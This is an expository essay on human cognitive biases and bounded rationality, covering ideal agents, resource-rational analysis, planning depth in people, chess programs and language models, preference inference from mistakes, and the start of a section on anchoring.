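# Human cognitive biases and the limits shared by all realistic agents

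## Ideal agents, limited agents and biased agents

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from how an ideally rational agent would judge or choose. Psychologists have described dozens since the early 1970s. For example, people overestimate how often extreme events happen, and they tend to be more confident in their answers than their accuracy warrants. Such errors lean in a predictable direction, unlike slips that cancel out over many people or occasions.

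Some biases result from limits on time, memory, data and computation that every physical agent has, whether a person, a rat or a computer. Others seem peculiar to human minds, and an agent with just as little time and memory but a different design might never show them. The difference matters to anyone trying to infer what a person wants from what the person does, because the observer has to decide which choices were mistakes and what caused them. It also matters to the debate over whether people are irrational, because an error that no physical agent could avoid is not evidence against human reason in particular.

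### The ideal agent

The ideal agent draws every logical consequence of what it believes, revises its beliefs by the rules of probability when evidence comes in, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, a survey of attempts to model thinking as the good use of scarce resources, write the last requirement as a formula. For a finite list of outcomes it is:

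a* = argmax over a of Σ u(o) × p(o | a)

Here a is an action and o an outcome. p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes that action, and the utility u(o) measures how good the outcome is to the agent. The sum runs over all the outcomes, and "argmax" picks the action for which it is largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the idea with two bets. An even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth €5 on average. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the bet is worth €0 on average, so an agent who cares only about the money prefers the even bet.

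Utility need not mean money or selfish gain. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles, and its rankings must not form a cycle. No gamble may be infinitely better or worse than another. And an agent that prefers gamble P to gamble Q must still prefer P when each has the same chance of being replaced by the same third gamble.

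For beliefs, the matching requirement is Bayes' rule:

P(w | E) = P(E | w) × P(w) / P(E)

In this rule, w is a possible state of the world and E is the evidence. P(w) is the agent's confidence in w before seeing E, P(E | w) is how likely E would be if w were true, P(E) is how likely E was overall, and P(w | E) is the confidence the agent ought to have in w after seeing E.

An ideal agent can still be ignorant. The textbook "economic man" has complete information about his options and perfect foresight of their consequences, but the three requirements above include neither. Someone who carries an umbrella through a dry day has made no error if rain was forecast.

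### Why no physical agent can be one

Even avoiding self-contradiction is too much to demand of a realistic agent. The simplest way to check a set of beliefs for consistency is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements involved. The beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. Each additional independent statement doubles the number of rows, so n statements need 2^n rows, and 140 statements need about 1.4 × 10^42.

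The philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, worked out how long such a table would take to check. He imagined a computer that checks one row in the time light takes to cross a proton, or roughly 3 × 10^23 rows a second, running for 20 billion years, his generous figure for the age of the universe. It would check just under 2 × 10^41 rows, too few to finish a table for 138 independent statements, which has about 3.5 × 10^41.

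The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells the example with 140 beliefs and gives the right total, but wrongly calls it the number of pairs of beliefs to compare. There are only 9,730 such pairs, which a laptop could check in an instant. Comparing pairs is not enough, because three beliefs can clash when no two of them do. For example, any two of the beliefs "Ann or Ben took the key", "Ann did not take it" and "Ben did not take it" can be true together, but all three cannot.

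Much better methods than truth tables exist. As *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) notes, modern programs often solve practical logic problems with millions of variables, though they fail on the hardest type of random problem at far smaller sizes. Whether some method could handle every case quickly is one form of the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers think the answer is no, but nobody had proved it when *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) described an attempt by a fleet of AI agents in late November 2026. Cherniak's arithmetic therefore shows that truth tables are too slow, but the claim that every method is too slow in some cases depends on a widely held conjecture.

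Richer logics have no such loophole. Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that once statements can contain "all" and "some", as they do in ordinary mathematics, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows from given premises. The perfect logician of rationality theory would therefore have to do something that no computer could do at any speed, and Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of this implication.

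Following probability theory is no easier. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, recognized the difficulty in the 1960s. If someone has to bet on a remote digit of π, the theory requires them to compute it first, because the digit follows from things they already know. This holds even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, but suspected that trying to include it would lead to paradox.

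Updating exactly on evidence also quickly becomes infeasible as problems grow. In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Davis gives the example of working out what causes what. Applying Bayes' rule exactly requires computing a probability for every possible pattern of causes, and the number of patterns grows at least exponentially with the number of variables. There are 25 possible patterns without loops for three variables and about 4 × 10^18 for ten. Davis also points out that for many common problems, even an approximation with guaranteed accuracy is intractable.

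Cherniak calls the general situation the "finitary predicament", meaning that an agent with a body, in one place, has finite means. Some philosophers still use the ideal agent, much as a physics course starts with frictionless planes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply, that physicists later add the friction back, while philosophers of the ideal agent often treat their first result as final. The ideal is still useful in the study of bias as a zero point for measurement, but people cannot be blamed for falling short of it.

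### Two meanings of "bounded"

In 1955 Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, psychology and early AI, called on economists to replace economic man with an agent that has the information and computing power of real organisms. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of a person who faces seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five. Simon saw the bounds as facts about the agent and its environment, and he considered behaviour rational if it suited both.

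Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two psychologists who began publishing together in the early 1970s, used the word "bounded" differently. They proposed that people judge probabilities and values by heuristics, simple rules that save effort and are right often enough to be useful. They designed experiments in which these rules go wrong, judging people's answers against those of an ideal agent. Kahneman later described the programme as a map of bounded rationality, by which he meant a map of the biases that separate people's beliefs and choices from the best ones, so "bounded" here describes how people fall short of the ideal.

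Researchers can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same choice. If gamble five was better, the person who stopped at gamble two chose worse than the ideal agent would have, and a psychologist in the Kahneman and Tversky tradition could record a bias. A follower of Simon would first ask how much time and effort looking further would have taken. Lieder and Griffiths complain that writers in the heuristics and biases tradition often invoked bounded rationality without specifying which limit was at work or how it produced the error. The complaint seems fair, because a limit explains an error only if someone can show how one led to the other.

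Building on Simon's work, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that simple rules not only save effort but can also give better predictions than complicated ones when data are scarce. A method with many adjustable parts fits chance features of a small sample that do not recur in new data. A rule that ignores most of the information avoids this error. The limit here is the shortage of data, which a faster brain would not remove.

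### Shared bounds, human limits and idiosyncratic errors

Shared bounds are the limits every physical agent faces. No agent can examine every consequence of its beliefs or gather evidence forever, and any agent that stores a lot of information has to spend time searching it.

Human limits come from the design of the human brain, and another agent might lack them. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work suggests the number may be nearer four. People can remember more by grouping items. For example, "yellow dog, red apples, catching frisbees, city park" is much easier to remember than the same eight words in random order. Practising some facts can also make people worse at remembering others. The psychologists Neil Macrae and Malcolm MacLeod gave people 20 facts about an invented island and had half of them practise ten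 of the facts. Those who practised remembered the other ten worse than people who had not practised at all. Computer memory lacks this limit, since opening one file does not erase another.

Idiosyncratic errors are biases that good use of limited resources does not explain, even after allowing for the resources particular to a human brain. An error that requires extra effort instead of saving it is a likely example.

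Many writers sort systematic errors into only two classes. Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, which is about teaching machines to infer what people want, separates the biases of behavioural economics from the effects of bounded cognition, such as forgetting and limited computational ability. This division works well enough for building a model, but it doesn't identify which errors are peculiar to humans, because an error can be both due to a limit and peculiar to humans. An error that comes from having room for four items in short-term memory is an example. It belongs with the shared bounds if the question is whether the person did as well as possible with the means available, but with the human quirks if the question is whether a differently built agent would make it. A writer who has only two classes can move such errors between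 them depending on the question, and so make people look almost wholly rational or thoroughly odd on the same evidence.

The boundaries of the middle group are also blurred. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) describes how, in the years before the discovery of penicillin, many microbiologists knew that mould causes clear spots in cultures of bacteria and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. Yet they did not consider that the mould might be releasing something that kills bacteria. Cherniak attributes this to people keeping their beliefs in compartments and searching only a few at a time. Any agent with a large memory needs some such arrangement, since searching all of it for every question would take too long, so the oversight partly reflects a shared limit. But which facts ended up in which compartment depends on human brains and human training.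 A small working memory is likewise partly a shared limit, since every agent's memory is finite, but the particular capacity is specific to humans.

### Making the best of a limited machine

If no real agent can be ideal, it is fairer to compare an agent with the best its own hardware allows. AI researchers including Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell developed such a standard, called bounded optimality, in the 1980s and 1990s. A program meets it by doing at least as well as any other program the same machine could run. Speed counts because the world keeps changing while the program computes, so a rough answer on time may be worth more than a perfect one that arrives late. On any given machine, at least one program must meet this standard, but there is no guarantee that any program can match the ideal agent.

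Lieder and Griffiths apply the idea to people under the name resource-rational analysis. They treat a mental process as the best trade between accuracy and the cost of thinking:

h* = argmax over h in H_B of ( expected u(result) − expected cost(t_h, ρ, λ) )

Here h is a heuristic, which in this broad sense means any procedure for reaching a judgement or decision, and H_B is the set of heuristics that brain B can carry out. The result is the judgement, decision or change of belief that the heuristic produces, and u(result) is its utility. In the cost term, t_h is how long the heuristic takes, ρ (rho) is the amount of mental resources it uses or blocks while it runs, and λ (lambda) is the value of what the person could otherwise have done with one unit of those resources for one unit of time. Both expected values depend on the environment E, the brain B and the starting point s₀, which combines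 the person's observations and existing beliefs.

We can illustrate the formula with invented numbers for the seven gambles. Suppose that reading all seven and taking the best wins $8.00 on average, that stopping at the first good enough gamble wins $7.40 on average, and that reading each gamble takes 20 cents' worth of attention. The full search nets $8.00 − $1.40 = $6.60. If the second gamble is the first good enough one, stopping there nets $7.40 − $0.40 = $7.00. The satisficer does better in this case, though the full search would do better if attention were free.

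People don't have to solve this equation themselves, which would take more thought than it saved. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of the optimising and left people with ready-made rules. Since those processes are limited too, the rules suit the circumstances that a person or their ancestors encountered, and may fail in others. Lieder and Griffiths write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer the equation as a way to turn assumptions about limits into testable models.

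Human limits enter through H_B. Lieder and Griffiths assume, for example, that counting and recalling a memory are among the brain's basic operations and that applying Bayes' theorem is not. A brain with these basic operations may perform as well as it can and still make errors that a pocket calculator would not. So a successful resource-rational explanation of an error does not show that all realistic agents share it. It shows only that the error is not idiosyncratic, and only if the restrictions on H_B are real. Someone who thinks people's failure to apply Bayes' theorem needs explaining will not be satisfied with an explanation that assumes it.

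### Error as noise

Economists and AI researchers who want to infer preferences from choices often take a shorter route. They assume that a person leans towards better options and otherwise errs at random. The usual form is softmax choice:

P(a) ∝ exp(α × EU(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person picks action a, EU(a) is that action's expected utility, and exp is the exponential function. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each option's exponential term by the total over all the options gives its probability. α (alpha) sets how reliable the person is. At α = 0 the choice is pure chance, and as α grows the person approaches always taking the best option. With two options one unit of utility apart, an α of 1 gives the better one a probability of 73 per cent and an α of 3 gives it 95 per cent. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones, which is realistic.

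Limited resources also give the model some theoretical support. The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that an agent that loses some utility for every bit of attention it uses, and uses its attention as well as possible, will choose by a rule closely related to softmax. Some real errors probably arise this way.

A bias is a systematic error rather than a random one. Evans and colleagues mention the person who smokes every day and regrets it. Suppose she smokes on 95 days out of 100. Under softmax choice with any positive α, the more frequent action must be the more valuable one, so an observer who relies on this model must conclude that she prefers smoking. Random errors average out with more observations, but a systematic error persists, so another year of watching her would only make the observer more certain of that conclusion. If her regret is a better guide to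 what she wants than her habit is, the observer needs a model of how she goes wrong.

### Four tests for the cause of an error

Researchers often use four tests to judge which kind of cause a bias has. The tests do not always agree, and each can mislead.

The derivation test is whether the error follows from a stated limit. This test is central to resource-rational analysis, which Lieder and Griffiths set out in five steps: describe the problem the mind is solving, posit the available operations and the resources they use, find the procedure that best balances performance against resource use, compare its behaviour with people's, and then refine the assumptions and repeat, or stop. The test is most informative when the limit is fixed before the comparison. In one task, people watch a cloud of moving dots and decide whether more of them drift left or right, earning points for correct answers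 over a fixed time. The standard model adds up the evidence for one side over the other until the balance reaches a threshold. In 2006, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues worked out which threshold earns the most points per second. People turned out to wait too long in this task, although psychologists have often concluded that people think too little and decide too fast. A shortage of time cannot explain this delay, so on this evidence the excess caution looks idiosyncratic, unless people care about being right for its own sake and the model has left that out.

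Success in this test is weaker evidence than failure. Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so deriving an error from a limit shows only that the limit could be the cause. Critics also charge that such explanations are empty, because the last step lets the researcher revise the limits and try again.

In the comparison test, researchers look for the same error in agents built differently. When people choose repeatedly between two options that win at random, many of them match their choices to the odds. If the left option wins 70 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent, they go left on about 70 per cent of trials. They then win 58 per cent of the time, while going left every time would win 70 per cent. Other animals do much the same. In 2014, Ed Vul and colleagues derived that an agent that takes time to imagine each possible outcome before choosing may do best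 to imagine very few. An agent that imagines a single outcome and acts on it will match the odds exactly. The derivation and the comparison both suggest that matching comes from a limit that humans share with other agents.

An error shared by two agents is stronger evidence of a shared limit when the agents are very different. Rats and people have a common ancestor and brains of the same basic plan, so an error that both make could be inherited. The same error in an organism without a brain would be better evidence. An agent that does the same task under equally tight limits without making the error is more decisive, because it shows that finite resources alone do not make the error unavoidable.

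The relaxation test loosens a limit and checks whether the error changes. An error that came from economising should shrink when people have more time, a pencil, a bigger prize or fewer distractions. In the invented example above, the person who stops at the second gamble when attention costs 20 cents a gamble should read more of them when it costs two cents. But it is hard to know which limit has been relaxed. Lieder and Griffiths note that people fail to look at all the alternatives even when information is free. Perhaps the cost of information was never the reason, or perhaps attention was still scarce when the information was free. An error may also outlast its cause for a while if the person is following a rule learned when time was short. A bias that shrinks when a particular limit is relaxed is therefore good evidence that the limit contributed to it, but a bias that persists is harder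 to interpret.

The last test, the correction test, checks whether people change their answer once they understand the error. If they do, they were failing by their own standards, and the original choice was improvable, meaning that a planner with the same information and aims but perfect optimisation would have chosen differently. If they understand the argument and stand by their choice, perhaps they wanted something the experimenter had not considered. Correction alone does not reveal what caused the error. A person who corrects an answer after one sentence of explanation evidently had the memory and time to do so, but the explanation may have supplied the reasoning that took too much effort to do alone.

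The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked at who makes these errors. In studies they brought together in 2000, they gave the same students a range of classic reasoning problems and compared the results with their scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. If an error comes from a shortage of mental capacity, people with more capacity should make it less often. Abler students did make fewer errors on many problems, including a well-known logic puzzle about turning over cards and the task of judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is hard to believe. But among students of equal ability, those more willing to question their own opinions still did better on several tasks, so computational limits did not explain all the errors. On a few problems, including some that ask people to combine a general statistic with evidence about a particular case,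 the abler students were no closer to the textbook answer. Stanovich and West took seriously the possibility that the textbook standard was wrong for those problems, or that the students had understood the question differently from the experimenters.

They also ran the correction test directly, by having students read arguments for and against the standard answer and then try the problem again. Several of the gaps between people and the ideal narrowed, and several did not.

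Comparing people with one another can reveal only the limits on which they differ. If a task is beyond every human being, the best and worst students both fail it, and their scores show no connection with ability even though lack of capacity fully explains the failure. The method therefore works well for studying human limits but reveals little about limits shared by all realistic agents, which are better studied by comparing humans with other kinds of agent.

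## Planning only a few steps ahead

The clearest limit shared by all realistic agents is how far ahead they can plan. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so each further move, counting both players' moves, multiplies the number of possible lines of play by about 35. Looking three moves ahead means considering about 43,000 lines, and looking six moves ahead means considering about 1.8 billion. A game often lasts 80 moves counted this way, and the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are at least 10^120 possible games.

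A computer a million times faster than another can search less than four moves deeper in the same time. Better search methods help more than faster hardware. A program that uses alpha-beta pruning drops a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one already examined. This never changes the result, and if the program happens to look at the best moves first, it can search six moves deep by scoring about 86,000 positions instead of 1.8 billion. Even so, the same effort reaches only about twice as deep, and each extra move still multiplies the work, so both people and machines have to stop long before the end of most games.

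### The horizon effect

A planner that stops early needs a way to judge the positions where it stops. Chess programs score them with a formula based on features such as how many pieces each side has. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) introduced the term "horizon effect" for the errors that result when something important lies just beyond the point where the search stops. Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through several examples.

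In the simplest case, a chess program that looks one move ahead captures a guarded rook with its queen. The program's score includes the captured rook but not the loss of the queen, because the opponent's reply lies outside the search. Programmers partly fixed this by having the program follow any further captures at the end of the normal search until the position is quiet.

That cure fails in Berliner's best-known example. A black pawn is attacking White's bishop. If the bishop retreats, Black advances another pawn and traps it, so White will lose the bishop whatever happens. A program that searches three moves deep finds this, but it also finds a line in which White pushes a pawn to threaten a knight, Black captures the pawn, and White retreats the bishop. After those three moves, the program searches only captures. The pawn advance that traps the bishop is not a capture, so the program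 scores the bishop as safe and gives up a pawn for nothing. On the next turn the threat is still there, and the program may now trade a rook for a less valuable bishop to delay the loss beyond the end of its search again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, until a winning position was hopeless.

The horizon can also make a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to becoming a queen. Two quiet bishop moves would guarantee the queen, but a three-move search does not reach that far. The program pushes the pawn at once and lets Black give up a knight for the pawn, a much smaller gain than a queen. An observer might conclude that the program values early rewards over later ones, although its scoring formula contains no such preference.

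Searching a little deeper only moves the problem. Some programs of the time extended their preferred line by two moves, which exposed threats that took one move to carry out but not longer ones. Still, a large enough increase in depth removes many errors. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, an updated version of a 1983 article, describes a position that Black wins easily by giving up a doomed rook. Many computers of the early 1980s instead sacrificed four pawns, one after another, to delay losing the rook, and only drew. Modern programs find the win in a second or two. Friedel adds that some positions people find fairly simple are still extremely hard for chess programs.

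By the tests described earlier, this is strong evidence of a shared limit. The error follows directly from where planning stops, and it appears in machines that share no ancestry with people. People make the same kind of mistake when they pull the front door shut with the keys still inside.

### How far ahead people look

Researchers can't observe a person's search directly, so they have to infer it from the person's moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, which leaves room for deep planning.

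Their model of a player scores a position by counting patterns such as two or three pieces in a line. It then builds a tree of possible continuations, extending whichever one currently looks best for both sides and discarding branches with low scores. The scores contain random noise, and the simulated player sometimes overlooks a pattern. The researchers adjusted these settings to predict each person's moves as well as possible. In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted 41 per cent of the moves left out of this fitting. It also predicted, more loosely, how long people took over a move and where on the board they looked.

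Planning depth in this model is the length of the best line in the tree, and for most people it was between four and six moves. Thirty people then played over five sessions, and their depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session. They gained 90 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, which is enough to score about 63 per cent against an opponent at their original level. The researchers attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Depth also grew among 1,000 users of a phone app who had played at least 100 games each. The improvement did not come from slower play in either group.

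Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place this result in an old debate about whether experts mainly recognise patterns or look further ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues' explanation involves both. Stronger players were better at reconstructing the relevant patterns from memory, so perhaps they take in each position faster and have time to examine more positions.

Another experiment, in which thirty people played with 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move, comes close to a relaxation test. Their estimated search depth rose with the time available, as expected if time is one of the limits on search. But they didn't play any better. According to the model, people with more time also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit. Relaxing one limit may therefore fail to improve a choice because another still applies.

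The figure of four to six moves may overstate how far ahead people plan. It is higher than players' own reports and several earlier estimates. The later moves in the model's plans are also vaguer than the first few, because noise builds up along each branch. The model stops searching at random, often long after its choice has settled, whereas people stop more strategically. When the researchers added a rule that ends the search once more thinking is unlikely to change the decision, the depth estimates fell, but depth still increased with practice.

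People who have never played a game before seem to look much less far ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play unfamiliar variants of noughts and crosses, each game only once. A model that looks one step ahead, and scores each move by how much it helps the player's own line or blocks the opponent's, predicted their 9,892 moves better than a model that searches about five moves deep. It gave the best account of play in 37 of 41 games. The deeper model also scored positions in a more expert way, so the models differed in more than depth. Looking one step ahead seems sensible for a beginner, because it takes about 500 times fewer evaluations of the board and still produces far better play than choosing at random.

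People also seem to adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem, at least when it requires no more than eight steps. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants collected gems in puzzles that required planning between one and eight steps ahead. At each of the eight levels, their first attempts best matched those of a simulated planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required.

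### Inferring the goal and the stopping point together

If people choose badly because they stop searching too soon, an observer who knows this should be able to infer their aims more accurately. Softmax choice treats errors as random noise and doesn't model when people stop searching. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a walker in a maze who can head for an orange star or a blue one. In one maze the walker goes to the orange star. In another, the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to find, and the walker goes to the blue star. Each star is worth the same in both mazes, so softmax choice predicts the same behaviour in both. An observer who assumes softmax choice would therefore best explain one trip to each star by concluding that the walker has no preference.

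Their alternative adds a hidden variable, the inference budget, which sets how long the walker searches. It works as follows:

1. Choose a planning procedure that can stop at any point and still give an answer.
2. Suppose that before each action, the agent draws a budget β from a range of possible budgets, with probabilities that differ from agent to agent.
3. Run the procedure for β steps and work out how likely the agent is to take each action at that point.
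4. Find the rewards and the budget probabilities that together make the observed actions most likely.

As a formula, the probability of action a in situation s is:

P(a | s) = Σ over β of p(β | η) × π(a | s, R, β)

R stands for the rewards the agent is pursuing, η (eta) describes how often this agent has each budget, and π is the probability that a planner with budget β would choose a. The formula sums over budgets because the observer never sees the budget. The sum takes little computation because a 20-step search includes every shorter search, so testing all 20 budgets takes no longer than testing the largest.

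A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the two star mazes can reveal both what a walker prefers and how long the walker searches. Suppose the walker prefers either orange or blue and searches either briefly or at length, with all four combinations equally likely at first, and departs from the predicted route on one trip in ten. The walker then goes to orange in the easy maze and blue in the hard one. Both trips match the prediction for a walker who prefers orange and searches briefly, so their probability under that combination is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Only one trip matches under each of the other three combinations, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two trips therefore raise the probability of the first combination from 25 per cent to 0.81 / (0.81 + 3 × 0.09), or 75 per cent.

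Jacob and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In the first, simulated walkers with search depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 looked for the best of five exits from a maze. The second used 46,994 rounds of a game in which a person sees three colours and describes one so that a partner can pick it out. The budget in this game is the number of times a player reasons about how the other will understand the words. The third task was predicting moves in human chess games. In chess, a search model that varies how much players rely on first impressions replaced softmax as the rival model.

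| What the models predict | Accuracy with hidden budgets | Accuracy of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Next step of simulated maze walkers | 44% | 20% (softmax) |
| Colour the speaker meant, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% (softmax) |
| Colour the speaker meant, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% (softmax) |
| Next chess move, players grouped by rating | 44.2% | 43.8% (first impressions) |

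The only large gain was in the mazes, where the researchers had built the walkers to match their own model. With human data the gain was small, and in one comparison the method did worse than softmax. The inferred budgets are more impressive, because they were larger for stronger chess players, for people facing stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to choose words without considering how a partner might misread them, while stronger players sometimes considered this.

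In the mazes, the method recovered the search depths almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to wrong estimates of how much the walkers valued each exit. In chess, they assumed that all players wanted to win instead of inferring their goals. So the method has been better at finding how far ahead planners searched than at finding their goals, which observers usually most want to know.

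### When the agent forgets

An agent can also plan well and still choose badly because it has forgotten something. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models an agent whose memories decay, but which makes the best choice it can given what it remembers. The agent starts in the corridor of a T-shaped maze. It has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, then walk to whichever arm at the top contains the same object. At each step, every stored sighting of the object has a probability θ of turning blank.

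The best strategy changes with θ. With perfect memory (θ = 0), the agent looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, it stays to collect several sightings, because a single sighting has a 22 per cent chance of lasting three steps, while the chance that at least one of three sightings lasts that long is 52 per cent. At θ = 0.7, the agent sometimes forgets on the way and returns to check. At θ = 1, it guesses without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory might think that the agent at θ = 0.7 was undecided or liked visiting the bottom room.

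Zhu and colleagues estimate θ from behaviour by keeping a list of candidate values and simulating many possible memories for each. After every observed action, they give more weight to the values whose simulated agents would probably have done the same. The estimate had lost 90 per cent of its initial error by step 45, and after 100 steps it was off by less than 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some values were hard to tell apart at first because they led to similar behaviour, as 0.4 and 0.6 did in one run.

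The researchers also trained a simulated assistant that could remind the agent of what it had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell it where to go. The assistant mostly left agents with good memories alone. It gave reminders to moderately forgetful agents and directions to those that would forget a reminder immediately. Knowing the cause of an error therefore helped the assistant choose a remedy. But all the agents were simulated, and the observer already knew the maze, the goal and the form their forgetting took. Real people forget in more complicated ways, and an observer rarely knows their goals in advance.

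### Telling a bad plan from a different goal

People make such inferences about each other all the time. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested how well they do it. In the first experiment, 18 people, not counting two the researchers excluded, watched animations of an agent trying to reach one of three gems in a maze. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. At several points the viewers guessed which gem the agent wanted, and they earned more for putting more weight on the right one.

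In one animation the agent wants the red gem, which is behind more than one door. It uses its only key on the first door without collecting the other two keys, and can no longer reach the gem. Viewers recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see that it would fail. A softmax model instead shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, the only one still within reach. The model assumes that the agent has already worked out the value of every position in the maze, and such an agent would hardly ever waste the key if it wanted the red gem.

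Alanqary and colleagues built a model in which the agent plans only a few steps, carries them out and then plans again. The agent can also perform an action it did not intend. The correlation between the model's estimates and the viewers' averaged 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The second experiment, with 27 people after exclusions, added mistakes about the goal itself. An agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it had spelled "paer", viewers inferred that it was trying to write "pear". The softmax model favoured words such as "reap", because they take fewer moves to reach from "paer". The fuller model allows the agent to confuse its goal with a similar one, and its inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with the viewers'.

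Noise did explain some mistakes well. In the maze, softmax did slightly better than the full model when the agent had taken a few wrong steps. It also did well with bad plans in the block task, where correcting the mistake took only one or two moves. Softmax seems good enough for brief slips, but it fails when a mistake has lasting effects or follows from a consistent misunderstanding. The researchers designed the animations to contain particular mistakes, so the experiments don't measure how often people make each kind in daily life.

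### Where the shared bound ends

Every planner facing a large problem must stop searching somewhere, but its design determines where it stops and which branches it ignores. Berliner's chess program considered only 1.5 to 3 moves in each position, and regularly looked ten moves ahead when the best programs of the day managed five. A ten-move search covers about 59,000 lines with three moves per position, and nearly 3 quadrillion with 35 moves per position. But the program missed some solutions that a shallow search of every move would have found.

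People also search selectively. The model that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to human players drops branches that look bad early on, so it can miss a win that begins badly. Alpha-beta pruning avoids this mistake because it drops a branch only after proving that the branch cannot change the result of the search. But people can also follow a narrow line of play very far ahead. Berliner describes a 19-move winning sequence that starts by giving up the queen, and he guessed that 99 per cent of chess masters would find it. Every realistic agent can look only so far ahead, but the particular way people search, and the errors it causes, are closer to a human limit.

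Planning can take a different shape in language models. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 14 models, including DeepSeek-R1 from 2025, play the same four-in-a-row game, and recorded every future move the models considered in their written reasoning. The models looked 1.8 moves ahead on average, though this is not strictly comparable with the human figure, which comes from a fitted model rather than from written reasoning. The models that won more often considered more alternatives for their next move. After the researchers accounted for this, looking deeper made no measurable difference to how often a model won.

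The deeper lookahead that the models did write also had almost no effect on their moves. The researchers deleted all the reasoning about the chosen move and let three models choose again. The models changed their moves in 32 to 60 per cent of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5 and 4.5 per cent, and restoring the deeper paragraphs as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to ignore distant predictions because those are unreliable. Another possibility is that nothing penalises a model for useless deliberation, whereas people find thinking effortful and so tend to do it only when it affects their choice. An observer who assumed that the written plan determined the move would overestimate how far ahead these models look, and might mistake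 a short-sighted blunder for a deliberate sacrifice.

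## Anchoring: stopping the adjustment too early

A person estimating an unknown number has to stop thinking at some point and give an answer, just as a chess player has to stop planning and move. In anchoring, the answer stays too close to the number the person started from, which psychologists call the anchor.

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people given 10, and 45 among people given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

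An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably had time for only the first few multiplications and guessed upwards from that result, which is larger in the descending order.

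Tversky and Kahneman explained both results with a heuristic they called anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from an initial value and adjust it, usually not far enough. The five-second limit is an obvious reason for stopping too soon in the multiplication task. It is less clear why people would stop too soon after watching a wheel of fortune, or why they would start from its number at all.

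### When it pays to stop early

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that stopping early can be the best trade between accuracy and the cost of thinking. Their model of a person making an estimate works as follows:

1. Start at the anchor.
2. Consider a random change, up or down.
3. If the new value seems more plausible than the current one, adopt it. If it seems less plausible, adopt it only sometimes. For example, adopt a value that seems half as plausible half of the time.
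4. Repeat this for a number of steps chosen in advance, and report the value reached.

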